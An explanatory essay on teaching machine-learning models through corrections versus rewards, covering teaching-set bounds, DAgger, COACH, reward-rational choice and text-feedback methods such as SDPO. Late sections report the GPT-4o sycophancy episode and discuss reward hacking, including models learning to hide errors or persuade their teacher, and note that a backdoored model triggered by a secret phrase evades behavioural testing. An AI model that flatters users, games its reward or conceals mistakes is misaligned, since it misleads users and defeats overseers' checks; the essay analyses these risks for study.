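A machine trained on all 4,000 points of a moon-shaped dataset had 123 support vectors. The procedure taught nearly the same boundary with 19 examples, chosen in five batches. The first batch had only two points and brought the accuracy above 75%.

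MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, was harder to compress. The procedure chose 4,445 images, about 7% of the collection. Of these, 4,357 were among the 32,320 support vectors of the machine trained on all the images.

The paper describes these subsets as giving the same final classifier, but the stopping rule was looser. Each run ended when the accuracy came within 0.01 of that of a learner trained on all the data, a gap of 600 images out of 60,000. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can also be wrong about different images. The remaining errors may well be on unusual cases, which would take the most examples to teach.

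### Querying the learner's uncertainty

The teacher can avoid labelling everything if the learner reports more than its predictions. In another protocol from the same paper, a query returns 0 or 1 when every hypothesis that agrees with the examples so far gives that answer, and "?" when they disagree. Software can find the answer by training twice, once with the input labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1. If both attempts fit all the examples, the answer is "?".

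The teacher goes through the inputs in random order and labels only those for which the learner returns "?". She can skip the rest without knowing their labels, because the learner's remaining hypotheses all agree on them and the target is one of those hypotheses. With a cut-off somewhere in the middle of a million numbers, she would label about 27 on average. After the first few, the learner returns "?" only for a number closer to the cut-off than every earlier number on its side, which soon becomes rare. The paper's general guarantee is far looser and allows about 765 examples for the same problem.

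The teacher learns from a "?" about other models that the learner could have produced from the same examples. She couldn't get this information by watching behaviour alone, because the current model's answers don't contain it.

### Why testing cannot rule out one hidden error

Both procedures query every input in X, and Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who doesn't know H can't avoid this. Suppose the learner has only two hypotheses. One is the target, which labels every input 0, and the other labels a single input 1 and the rest 0. One example at that input would rule out the wrong hypothesis, but the teacher doesn't know which input it is. If she has neither queried nor taught some input, the learner may be using a hypothesis that is wrong only there, and its answers to all her queries would still be correct.

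Without assumptions about how a model works, certifying it completely from its behaviour alone requires checking every input. That may be feasible for a controller with a few thousand possible states, but a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces can receive about 10^470 different 100-piece prompts.

Random testing can still show that errors are rare, which is often all a user needs to know. It isn't enough if a single failure would be a disaster, or if someone is searching for an input that makes the model fail.

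Assumptions about the model greatly reduce the number of queries a tester needs. If the tester knows that the model classifies points on a line by a single cut-off, checking it takes only two queries, one on each side of the correct value. But the check is only as reliable as the assumption, which the tester has to justify with evidence other than the model's answers, such as the training procedure or an inspection of the model's inner workings.

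The lower bound is for the worst case, a model that is perfect except on one arbitrary input. Few people would expect ordinary training to produce such a model, but someone who trained a model to misbehave only after a secret phrase would have built something very close to it.

### Correcting one part of an answer

So far the teacher has supplied only labels. Richer corrections raise other questions, partly because many outputs can be right in one part and wrong in another.

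*Learning from partial correction* (Dasgupta and Luby, 2017) gives the example of a biologist who helps a program arrange a large number of species in a family tree. The tree is too big to read as a whole, so in each round the program picks six species at random, such as dolphin, elephant, mouse, rabbit, whale and zebra, and displays only the branches that connect them. The biologist either accepts this small tree or fixes one flaw in it, for instance by stating that the dolphin and the whale belong to a group that excludes the zebra. Six species form 20 groups of three, and she has to correct only one of them.

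In an older model, learning from *equivalence queries*, the learner presents its entire concept and the teacher accepts it or gives a counterexample. Dasgupta and Luby point out that a whole concept may be very large or, like a neural network, hard to understand, so a random snapshot is easier to judge.

The expert chooses which flaw to fix, so her corrections are not a random sample of the model's errors. But Dasgupta and Luby prove that the learner succeeds even if her choices are as unhelpful as possible. If each snapshot has *c* parts and the goal is a model that errs on at most a fraction ε of snapshots, the number of rounds is at most proportional to (*c*/ε) × log(|H|/δ).

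The expert's choice of which error to correct can make a big difference within that limit. Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and the right one is 0, so every positive number should get the label 1. In every round the expert sees the same 20 numbers, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1. The learner starts with a cut-off of 1, so all 20 labels are wrong at first. If she corrects 0.05, all 20 are right after one round. If she makes the natural choice and corrects the most glaring error each round, which is the one farthest above the true cut-off, the learner lowers its cut-off only slightly each time and is about halfway to 0 after ten rounds.

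In this example, the subtlest error is the most useful one to correct, because its correction implies all the others. This may not hold in general, because which correction implies the most depends on the learner's hypotheses. A teacher who sees only behaviour doesn't know those hypotheses.

The method also works when training takes a lot of compute, because the learner can collect many corrections before it changes its model. With the right schedule, it needs at most 4*c* different models, or 80 for the family tree.

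### Naming the feature that separates two examples

The remark that a chair, unlike a table, has a back is another type of correction, which theorists call *discriminative feature feedback*. *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) defines it precisely. The learner sees a seahorse, classifies it as a mammal and names a similar animal it has seen before, a horse. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and that, unlike the horse, it lives in water. The feature doesn't have to separate all fish from all mammals, and this one doesn't, since whales live in water too.

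Their algorithm keeps a list of rules, each attached to an animal it has seen. In an experiment with 101 animals and 21 features, it started with a frog, so "amphibian" became its answer for any animal that no rule covered. It then misclassified a herring and added the rule that animals without legs are fish. This rule failed on a sea snake, which also has no legs. The program acting as teacher corrected it by labelling the sea snake a reptile and indicating that, unlike the herring, it has no fins. The algorithm then narrowed its rule for fish to animals with fins and no legs. It made 14 mistakes in this run before it classified every animal correctly, although the teacher picked distinguishing features at random.

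The proof of a general limit assumes that the inputs fall into *m* groups, such as land mammals or bony fish. Members of a group share a label, and for any two groups with different labels, some single feature separates them. Each group gives rise to at most one rule, and a rule can have at most *m* features, because each feature added to it permanently excludes another group. Every mistake adds one feature to the list of rules, so the algorithm makes at most *m*² mistakes.

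With ten groups, that is at most 100 mistakes, and in some cases the algorithm makes at least 36. The number of available features doesn't matter and may be infinite. By contrast, a teacher who gives only labels may need more examples as the number of possible features grows, as with the decision stumps.

In the published NIPS 2018 reviews of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, one reviewer's main concern was that the method seemed to leave all the work of producing the model to the user. The objection is fair in that the teacher supplies every feature in the rules. But she supplies them one at a time, in response to a specific confusion, and it is usually easier to name a difference between two things, such as a seahorse and a horse, than to define a category such as fish.

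Unusually, the method requires the learner to report which earlier example its answer was based on. In a neural network, no single example plays that role. A developer could find the training example with the most similar internal activations, but that example may have had little influence on the answer.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an example of how much explanations can help a learner. Each input has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and a single unknown feature determines the label. If the learner receives only labels, an opponent who chooses the inputs can force a mistake in every round. With explanations, the learner can answer "no" until it makes a mistake, each time comparing the input with one that has none of the features. When it makes its first mistake, the teacher names the feature that separates the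 two inputs. This is the feature that determines the label, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

### Teachers who make mistakes

All of these guarantees assume a teacher who is never wrong. This is a serious weakness for the weight-doubling procedure, because a single wrong label rules out the target. A careful teacher who mislabels one example in 100 has about a one in 1,000 chance of labelling 690 examples correctly. The machine-learning experts who labelled the same pages twice for Kulesza and his co-authors were much less consistent than such a teacher would be.

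Bar Oz and colleagues worked out how a teacher's errors affect the number of mistakes a learner makes with feature feedback. Suppose the learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher, and the real teacher is wrong in up to *k* rounds. The learner can use the method meant for a perfect teacher and restart it whenever it has made more than *d* mistakes since the last start, which can happen only if the teacher has been wrong in that time. It then makes at most (*k* + 1)*d* + *k* mistakes. For *d* = 10 and *k* = 3, the limit is 43.

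For some problems, hardly any method can do better than starting from nothing, wasteful as that seems. In the hardest case constructed, every learner makes at least 35 mistakes with these numbers. Each error by the teacher can therefore add almost as many mistakes as learning the whole concept again. When a teacher gives only labels, each additional wrong label eventually adds only about one more mistake. Explanations can teach faster than labels, but errors in them can also cause more mistakes.

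How much damage a teacher's errors do depends on the problem. For concepts made up of *m* groups, *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) gives an algorithm for which each teacher error adds a number of mistakes proportional to *m*, although learning the concept can take a number of mistakes proportional to *m*². *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) studies the related case of a teacher who chooses training examples with limited and noisy knowledge of the task or the learner.

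### Do the guarantees apply to neural networks?

The black-box theorems also assume that the learner stays consistent with every example it has received, but neural networks often don't. Training reduces the average error but may leave some examples wrong, and later training can undo an earlier correction.

This would slow the weight-doubling procedure and could stop it altogether. If a network returns to a classifier whose mistakes already weigh more than 1, the teacher adds no examples in step 3, and if the network then returns the same classifier again, the procedure is stuck. A developer can make this less likely by retraining the network on all the examples in every round, but this soon takes too much computation for a large model. In the experiments, which included a convolutional network that classified images of clothing, accuracy on the full image collections stayed below 100%, and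 the runs ended only because the stopping rule allowed some errors.

A more basic problem is that a large network can often fit any labels. If H contains every possible labelling of a million inputs, then for each input there is a hypothesis that is wrong about that input and right about all the others, so the smallest teaching set is the whole million. The uncertainty queries also fail, because the network can fit either label for an input it hasn't seen, and the answer is always "?".

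Yet networks trained on a small share of all possible images can classify new ones well. The theorems cover the worst case, in which the learner may pick the least helpful hypothesis that fits, and training evidently doesn't do that. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour* (Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, 2020) therefore proves better bounds for two less adversarial kinds of learner, those that prefer hypotheses close to their current one and those that pick at random among the hypotheses that fit. It also covers the case where the learner can't represent the target and the teacher must aim for the best available approximation.

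A network that a developer fine-tunes in small steps resembles the first of these learners, though nobody can tell from its answers how closely. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, 2017) studies an intermediate case, in which the teacher knows the learning algorithm but represents the examples with different features from the learner's. She uses queries to estimate how the two sets of features correspond. The learner is a linear model, for which this correspondence is far simpler than it would be for a deep network.

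## How a correction differs from a reward

The teachers in these theorems always give the learner specific information, such as the right label or a feature that separates two animals. A teacher who gives rewards only rates the learner's output. This difference affects how much the learner finds out from each reply, how easily it can locate a mistake, which situations the feedback covers, and what training pushes the learner to do.

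### Information in one reply

Suppose a classifier has to put a page into one of 100 categories and considers them all equally likely. In information theory, a reply that had probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits, so one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. If the teacher names the right category, the classifier gains log₂(100), or about 6.6 bits, which is all it needs for this page. If she only tells it that its first guess is wrong, 99 categories remain, and it gains log₂(100/99), or about 0.015 bits. It takes 50 such replies to rule out half the categories and gain one bit. A classifier that never repeats a guess needs 50.5 guesses on average to find the right category.

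If the first guess is right, the reply carries the full 6.6 bits. But this happens only one time in 100, so the average reply to a first guess carries about 0.08 bits.

A right-or-wrong reply carries at most one bit of information, which it does when the learner has an even chance of being right. With only two labels, as in the gardening classifier, the learner can infer the right label from "wrong". The advantage of a correction therefore depends on how many outputs are possible and how much the learner already knows.

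Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared a learner that is told only whether each guess is right with one that is told the right label. If some hypothesis in the learners' class fits all the labels, the first learner makes at most 8·|Y|·log|Y| times as many mistakes as the second, where |Y| is the number of possible labels. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (2024) lowered this factor to one proportional to |Y|, which is the best possible bound in general. With 100 labels, the first learner may make on the order of 100 times as many mistakes.

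The content of a reply can matter as much as its size. If the 100 categories were numbers and the teacher answered "too high" or "too low", the learner could halve the range with each guess and would need at most seven. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) describes a method for training robots with such replies. For example, the trainer says only whether the robot should increase or decrease its steering angle, not what the correct angle is.

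The gap could be very large for language models, whose outputs can run to thousands of tokens (word pieces). Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that supervised training supplies information in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas reinforcement learning supplies roughly one bit per output. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 maths problems, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. A small change to the model should be enough to store so little information. The company found that adjusting about 3 million added parameters worked as well as retraining all 8 billion in the model. In supervised training on larger datasets, small sets of added parameters did worse than retraining the whole model.

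This supports the estimate, but a count of bits doesn't measure how useful they are. Much of the information in a written answer concerns the choice of synonyms or the order of sentences, while the single bit in a reward may settle whether a proof is right. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning in language models puzzling given such arguments. It probably works partly because a pretrained model starts far from uniform belief. If the model already solves a problem in half its attempts, each reward carries a full bit about what the developer wants to improve.

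### Locating the mistake

Suppose a summary of 20 sentences contains one wrong figure. A teacher who corrects the figure also shows the learner where the mistake is. If she gives the summary a low score instead, the learner can't tell from the score which of the 20 sentences is wrong. Researchers call the problem of working out which part of an output led to the reward *credit assignment*.

A reward doesn't show which steps of an attempt were useful, so reinforcement learning relies on repetition. In one common method, the model attempts the same problem several times, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If one attempt in four succeeds and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25. The algorithm then makes every step of the successful attempt more likely (with a weight of 0.75) and every step of the other three less likely (with a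 weight of −0.25). A pointless step in the successful attempt therefore gets the same weight as the decisive one. Over many problems this tends to even out, because useful steps occur more often in successful attempts. But if all four attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

A correction avoids this only if the teacher puts it in the right place. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) argues that mistakes in long tasks with tools often become visible only when the whole attempt is considered. In its method, a stronger model reads the entire attempt before marking the first error, and the weaker model then continues from the corrected step on its own. If the stronger model marks a harmless step as the error, the weaker one learns something false. A reward for the final result doesn't carry this risk because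 nobody has to locate the error.

### When one error leads to another

A robot's or chatbot's mistakes affect the situations it faces next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one page doesn't change the next page. A robot or chatbot that learned only by imitating a competent teacher may never have seen the situations its mistakes lead to, or how to recover from them, because the teacher doesn't make those mistakes.

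Suppose a program has to write 100 digits, all of them 0. It has learned from demonstrations to repeat the previous digit, but it slips 1% of the time. After a slip, it repeats the wrong digit until another slip happens to correct it. It gets about 29 digits wrong on average, according to a formula that *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes for problems of this type. For ten digits, the average is about 0.5, so a task ten times as long produces more than 50 times as many mistakes. In general, an imitator that errs with probability ε in the situations its teacher reaches can make up to *T*²ε mistakes in a task of *T* steps.

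Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to prevent this:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on her actions.
2. The learner performs the task, while software records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The learner retrains on all the data collected so far and returns to step 2.

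In the example, the expert would see the program about to write a second 1 and tell it to write 0. If the program then has a 1% chance of error on each digit, regardless of the previous one, it gets only one digit in 100 wrong on average.

The extra cost of using the learner instead of the expert is then at most about *uT*ε, plus a constant. Here *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The guarantee has several conditions:

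- The expert can give the right action in every situation the learner reaches, including ones she would never get into herself.
- Some policy (a rule for choosing actions) that the learner can represent has a low error rate ε across all the situations collected.
- Mistakes are recoverable, so *u* stays small however long the task is. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the limit is quadratic again.
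- The learning algorithm is "no-regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Retraining on all the data has this property when the loss is strongly convex, a condition that deep networks don't generally meet.
- The number of rounds is large enough, roughly in proportion to *uT*.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track, with a person demonstrating the steering. A model trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more of them, because the laps were all much alike and didn't show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of corrections and never fell after 15. In *Super Mario Bros.*, a model trained only on demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert in that game always jumped well before reaching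 them.

The theoretical case for DAgger is weaker than it looked at the time. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that plain imitation can also achieve linear growth if the learner trains with logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving the expert's action a low probability. Roughly speaking, the quadratic limit takes the error rate per step as fixed, but longer demonstrations also give the learner more steps to learn from. The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same policy at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Under those conditions, live corrections can't improve on imitation in general without further assumptions. Foster and colleagues accept that such corrections help in practice and suggest current theory is too coarse to explain why.

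There is recent evidence of this from language models that fix bugs in software. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, let a small model and a larger teacher take turns at random within each task, with the teacher's share shrinking over time. At every turn the teacher also supplied the action it would have taken, and the small model trained on those actions. The table gives the share of 466 test tasks that each version solved:

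| Training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reward for passing tests | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitating the teacher's successful attempts | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Learner's own attempts, scored token by token by the teacher | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The poor result for rewards is weak evidence about rewards in general. That version trained on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for the others, and the untrained models rarely succeeded, so most rewards carried little information. DAgger's gain over the next-best method was 18 tasks for the smaller model. Much of that could be chance, though the larger model showed a similar gain. Li and colleagues also measured how far the small model's choices differed from the teacher's in situations the small model had reached by itself. The difference fell and then rose during training with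 plain imitation but stayed low with DAgger, as one would expect if the corrections supplied what the demonstrations lacked.

### What people mean by a score

Unlike the rewards discussed so far, such as the result of a software test, the numbers people give are not a fixed measure of quality. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After every step, the workers set a slider between −50 (punishment) and 50 (praise).

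The researchers had programmed the dog's behaviour in advance. For two rounds it walked straight through the green squares, took a safe detour or took the best route, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the detour. Workers tended to praise the first step of the detour if their dog had previously walked through the squares (median score 24), and to punish it if the dog had taken the detour all along (−23.5) or had been taking the best route (−18).

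An algorithm that treats such scores as ordinary rewards can go badly wrong. If a trainer praises each step towards the goal and ignores steps away from it, a dog that maximises total praise will walk back and forth forever. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which interprets a score as an *advantage*:

A(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) − V(*s*)

Q is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action *a* in situation *s* and then behaves as usual, and V is the total to expect if it behaves as usual from the start. The action's advantage is Q minus V. Suppose the route through the squares is worth 2, the detour 6 and the best route 8. The detour has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually walks through the squares and −2 for a dog that usually takes the best route. As the dog adopts a better route, that route's advantage falls to zero, so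 the trainer can gradually stop praising the dog for taking it.

However, the formula gives zero for a dog that already takes the detour, while the workers gave that dog clearly negative scores. They may have been comparing what it did with the behaviour they were supposed to teach. The experiment shows that feedback depends on what the learner currently does, but it doesn't show that feedback equals the advantage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, a 2019 paper that extended COACH to the game Minecraft, describes human feedback as an unbiased estimate of the advantage, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

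Like a correction, each of these scores applies to a particular step and indicates whether the learner should do it more or less often. But the scores don't give the right action, and matching a score to its step is difficult when the learner acts quickly. MacGlashan and colleagues trained a robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds late, so their scores arrive 6 to 24 decisions after the step they are judging. COACH compensates for an assumed delay and spreads each score over several earlier decisions.

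### One formula for corrections and rewards

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all such feedback as evidence about one underlying reward function *r*, which represents what the person really wants. Whatever she does, she is choosing an option *c* from a set C of things she could have done. The probability of her choice is

P(*c* | *r*) = exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*))) / Σ exp(β *r*(ψ(*c*′)))

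where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in C. The function ψ translates an option into the behaviour it stands for, and β measures how reliably she chooses the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random.

| Feedback | What the person could choose | What each choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of two behaviours | The behaviour itself |
| Correction | Any push on the robot's arm | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position |
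| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what she had expected instead |
| Switching off | Off, or nothing | Stopping there, or carrying on |

The robot then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each possible reward function by the probability of the person's choice under it. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to want it to keep off the rug or to take the shortest path across it. Her preferred path is worth 1 to her and the other is worth 0. With β = 2, she chooses her preferred path 88% of the time. If she picks the path around the rug, the robot's belief that she wants it off the rug rises from 50% to 88%, and a second independent choice of the same kind would raise it to 98%. If she were less reliable, with β = 0.5, the first choice would raise it only to 62%.

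A correction usually carries more information than a reward because a person who corrects a robot by choosing one push out of hundreds has rejected all the others, while someone who presses +1 has rejected only one alternative. Jeon and colleagues found that, in simulated environments, demonstrations were most informative when the robot's estimate of the reward was still very uncertain, and comparisons were more useful later for refining it.

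The robot usually has to guess what options the person had, and this is the method's weak point. If a person pushes the arm five centimetres because she can't reach any farther, a robot that assumes she could have pushed it any distance will conclude that she wanted exactly five. It can then end up with a worse idea of what she wants than if it had ignored the push.

### The case for rewards

A learner that copies corrections is trained to match the teacher's behaviour, not to surpass it. DAgger also requires the teacher to know what to do in every situation. To give a reward, she only has to recognise a good result, and people can often check a proof they couldn't have written or time a race they couldn't have run. Thinking Machines rewarded a model only for correct final answers in mathematics, and the model began to check its work and abandon failed approaches without a teacher having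 to demonstrate this. Its pretraining data probably contained such reasoning already, so the rewards may have brought out an existing ability more than they created a new one.

Rewards are also quicker to give, since rating an answer takes one click and rewriting it may take an hour. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that animal trainers have taught dogs to guide blind people with little more than positive and negative signals. A reward also allows for many good answers, whereas a rewritten answer sets one of them as the target, including its author's favourite phrases.

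The biggest practical advantage of rewards is coverage. A teacher can correct only the outputs she reads, but a reward model fitted to her ratings can score millions that no one will ever read, including some on subjects she never rated. Its scores on those subjects are extrapolations, and training then favours whatever it overrates.

### Reward hacking

Li and colleagues describe several training methods with one expression. Leaving aside an optional limit on how far the model may change, each method adjusts the learner's policy π to increase the average of

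*w*(*s*, *a*) × log π(*a* | *s*)

In imitation learning and DAgger, the teacher provides the actions *a* and the weight *w* is always 1, so the learner does best by matching the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the actions come from the learner and *w* is the advantage, so the learner does best by finding whatever scores highest, whether or not anyone had thought of it.

*Reward hacking* happens when the highest-scoring behaviour isn't what the designers wanted. It can happen even when the score is well designed. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's scores contain independent errors with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the top answer will score about 4.6 above average, but its quality will be only about 2.3 above. The other half of the score is error, because choosing the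 highest score favours answers that the reward model overrates. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, nearly all of the apparent gain can be error.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

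The tests before release also relied heavily on scores. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision. It changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

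It is uncertain how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a separate test of each. It called its explanation an early assessment and mentioned that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also sometimes made sycophancy worse. But the episode shows why it is hard to check a reward with more of the same reward. Users who enjoyed the flattery gave it good ratings in training, and similar users gave the finished model good ratings in the trial. The testers' unease was the more useful signal, although too vague to count as a correction. OpenAI would have found it harder to overrule a tester who had marked a particular answer and written "he is about to quit his job on impulse, so don't congratulate him".

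### Can a learner game its corrections?

A model that only imitates corrected answers has no score to raise. If the person writing the corrections praises users a little too much, the model will probably learn to do the same, but it isn't rewarded for flattering users more than the corrections do. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because if mild flattery raises the score, stronger flattery may raise it further.

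A teacher can correct only the errors she notices. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and she can recognise 80 of them. If her corrections remove all 80, the model has improved, but the 20 she can't recognise remain. She now finds no errors and may trust the model completely. Rewards have the same limitation and a further risk, because a model can raise its score by replacing errors the teacher would notice with ones she wouldn't.

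That danger returns if developers turn corrections into a score. They do this deliberately when they use corrections to estimate a reward function, as in Jeon and colleagues' scheme, and then train the model to maximise it. They can also do it unintentionally, for example by training a model to need as few corrections as possible. The model could then learn to make fewer mistakes, but it could also learn to hide them, write answers too long to check, or persuade the teacher that she is wrong. Even if developers only use the number of corrections to decide which version to release, they will tend to select models whose errors are hard to see.

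## Corrections and critiques in training language models

Training changes a language model's weights so that some tokens become more likely and others less likely. A remark such as "this step is wrong because you divided by zero" is not a score or a finished answer, so a developer who wants to train on it has to work out which tokens it concerns and what should replace them.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give a small example. A model has to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, which includes n, and receives the feedback "Don't include n." A developer could use this remark in four ways:

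1. Have the model revise its answer, then train it to give the revised answer straight away.
2. Mark "+ 1" as the faulty part and train the model to write that part less often.
3. Compare the probability of each token before and after the model reads the remark, and train the model towards the second set of probabilities.
4. Leave the weights alone and add the remark to the prompt whenever a similar request comes in.

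The remark is debatable, because "from 1 to n" usually includes n, but all four methods would make the model follow it anyway. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of such methods, warns that models may learn to follow any critique, even an incorrect one.

### Training on a revised answer

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of the first method, which Scheurer and others used in 2023. The model answers a question, receives criticism and writes a revised answer. If the revision is better, the developer trains the model to produce it from the original question alone, so that the model learns to answer that well without criticism.

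In this version, the model learns nothing from failed revisions. Song and colleagues therefore weight each revision by its reward minus the average reward of the model's first attempts.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the common method of comparing attempts within a group, would subtract the revisions' own average. The better the criticism, the less the model would learn this way. If 95% of revisions are right and the model writes eight per problem, all eight are right about two times in three. Every weight is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the eight correct answers.

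Song and colleagues also tried training the model to predict the criticism. The model sees a problem and its own attempt, and learns to write what the critic wrote. It can learn from every word of the criticism, even when all its attempts have failed, though this training doesn't show it a corrected answer. The developer combines this with ordinary training on rewards.

### Scoring spans and steps

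The second method scores parts of an answer separately. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) cites earlier work by Uesato, Lightman and others, who found that rewarding each step of a maths solution works better than giving one reward for the whole. A low score for "+ 1" locates the mistake, but the model still has to find the replacement by trial and error.

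*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes a way to get replacement text as well as feedback. People highlight the passages they like and dislike and tick boxes to give their reasons. The model then rewrites the answer step by step, and the versions before and after a change form a training pair.

Developers can train on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the model π to increase

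log σ(β [log π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺) − log π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻)])

*y*⁺ is the preferred version, *y*⁻ is the rejected one, and π₀ is the model before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the developer sets the constant β. If both versions begin with the same words, those words contribute equally to both terms and cancel out. Training therefore acts on the first change and everything after it, so small edits make more precise corrections than complete rewrites.

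### Learning to answer as if the remark had been in the prompt

The third method is *self-distillation*. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation, the student and teacher are the same model, except that the teacher's prompt includes the remark.

Hübotter and colleagues call their version SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization). The model first answers a question *x* and receives feedback *f*. The software then goes through the existing answer and gives each token *y*ₜ the weight

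*A*ₜ = log [π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) / π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎)]

where *y*₍<ₜ₎ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose that "+" had a probability of 0.9 before the model read "Don't include n" and has 0.1 afterwards. Its weight is log(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2, so training makes it less likely. If "range" had a probability of 0.95 both times, its weight is zero and training leaves it alone. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same weight.

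Nobody has to mark the faulty token, because the model uses the remark to locate it. The method also adds little time, since calculating probabilities for an existing answer is much faster than generating a new one. The developer has to treat the teacher's probabilities as fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could reduce the difference between the two copies by making the remark stop affecting the teacher's probabilities.

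Like DAgger, SDPO corrects the learner in situations the learner reached on its own, but the quality of its teacher is limited by how well the model interprets the feedback.

### Leaving the remark in the prompt

A teacher can also store a remark as a conditional patch, such as "if a user asks for a range of numbers, leave out the last one". Software adds the patch to the prompt only when the condition holds. The patch takes effect immediately, and the teacher can delete it if it causes trouble. However, the software has to classify whether the condition holds, and it can get this wrong.

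A stored remark also helps only if the model can act on it. Song and colleagues compared their methods with Feedback Descent, which improves text through pairwise comparisons without changing the model's weights. On one set of logic puzzles, Feedback Descent solved 5.5%, about the same as the untrained model's 5.8%. On a story-writing test, it scored 8.25 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for GRPO. Written advice seems better at changing a model's style than at giving it a skill it lacks.

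### Text feedback compared with rewards

The table compares training on rewards alone with training that also uses text feedback. A program or another model produced the feedback in every row, so the results don't show how well feedback from people works. For Song and colleagues' tests, the last column shows results for the method that predicts the criticism.

| Test | Source of the feedback | Reward alone | With text feedback |
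|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming (Hübotter and colleagues) | Error messages and failed tests, plus the model's own successful attempts | 41.2% | 48.8% |
| Knights and Knaves logic puzzles (Song and colleagues) | A critic with 235 billion parameters | 37.3% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles (Song and colleagues) | The same critic | 38.5% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (Song and colleagues) | The same critic | 55.8% | 63.6% |
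| AIME 2024, a harder maths competition (Song and colleagues) | The same critic | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Difficult maths problems (Kara and Ersoy) | A critic with 32 billion parameters that had a reference solution | 19.7% | 35.8% |

Text feedback produced better results in every comparison, but the methods rarely required equal resources. The programming test comes closest to an equal comparison, because running the code produces the error messages anyway. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 131 contest problems. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated answers. They also tried fine-tuning the model on the teacher copy's successful answers, which is close to the first method. The fine-tuned model solved 42.7% of the problems, and its training required twice as many generated answers as SDPO for the same number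 of steps.

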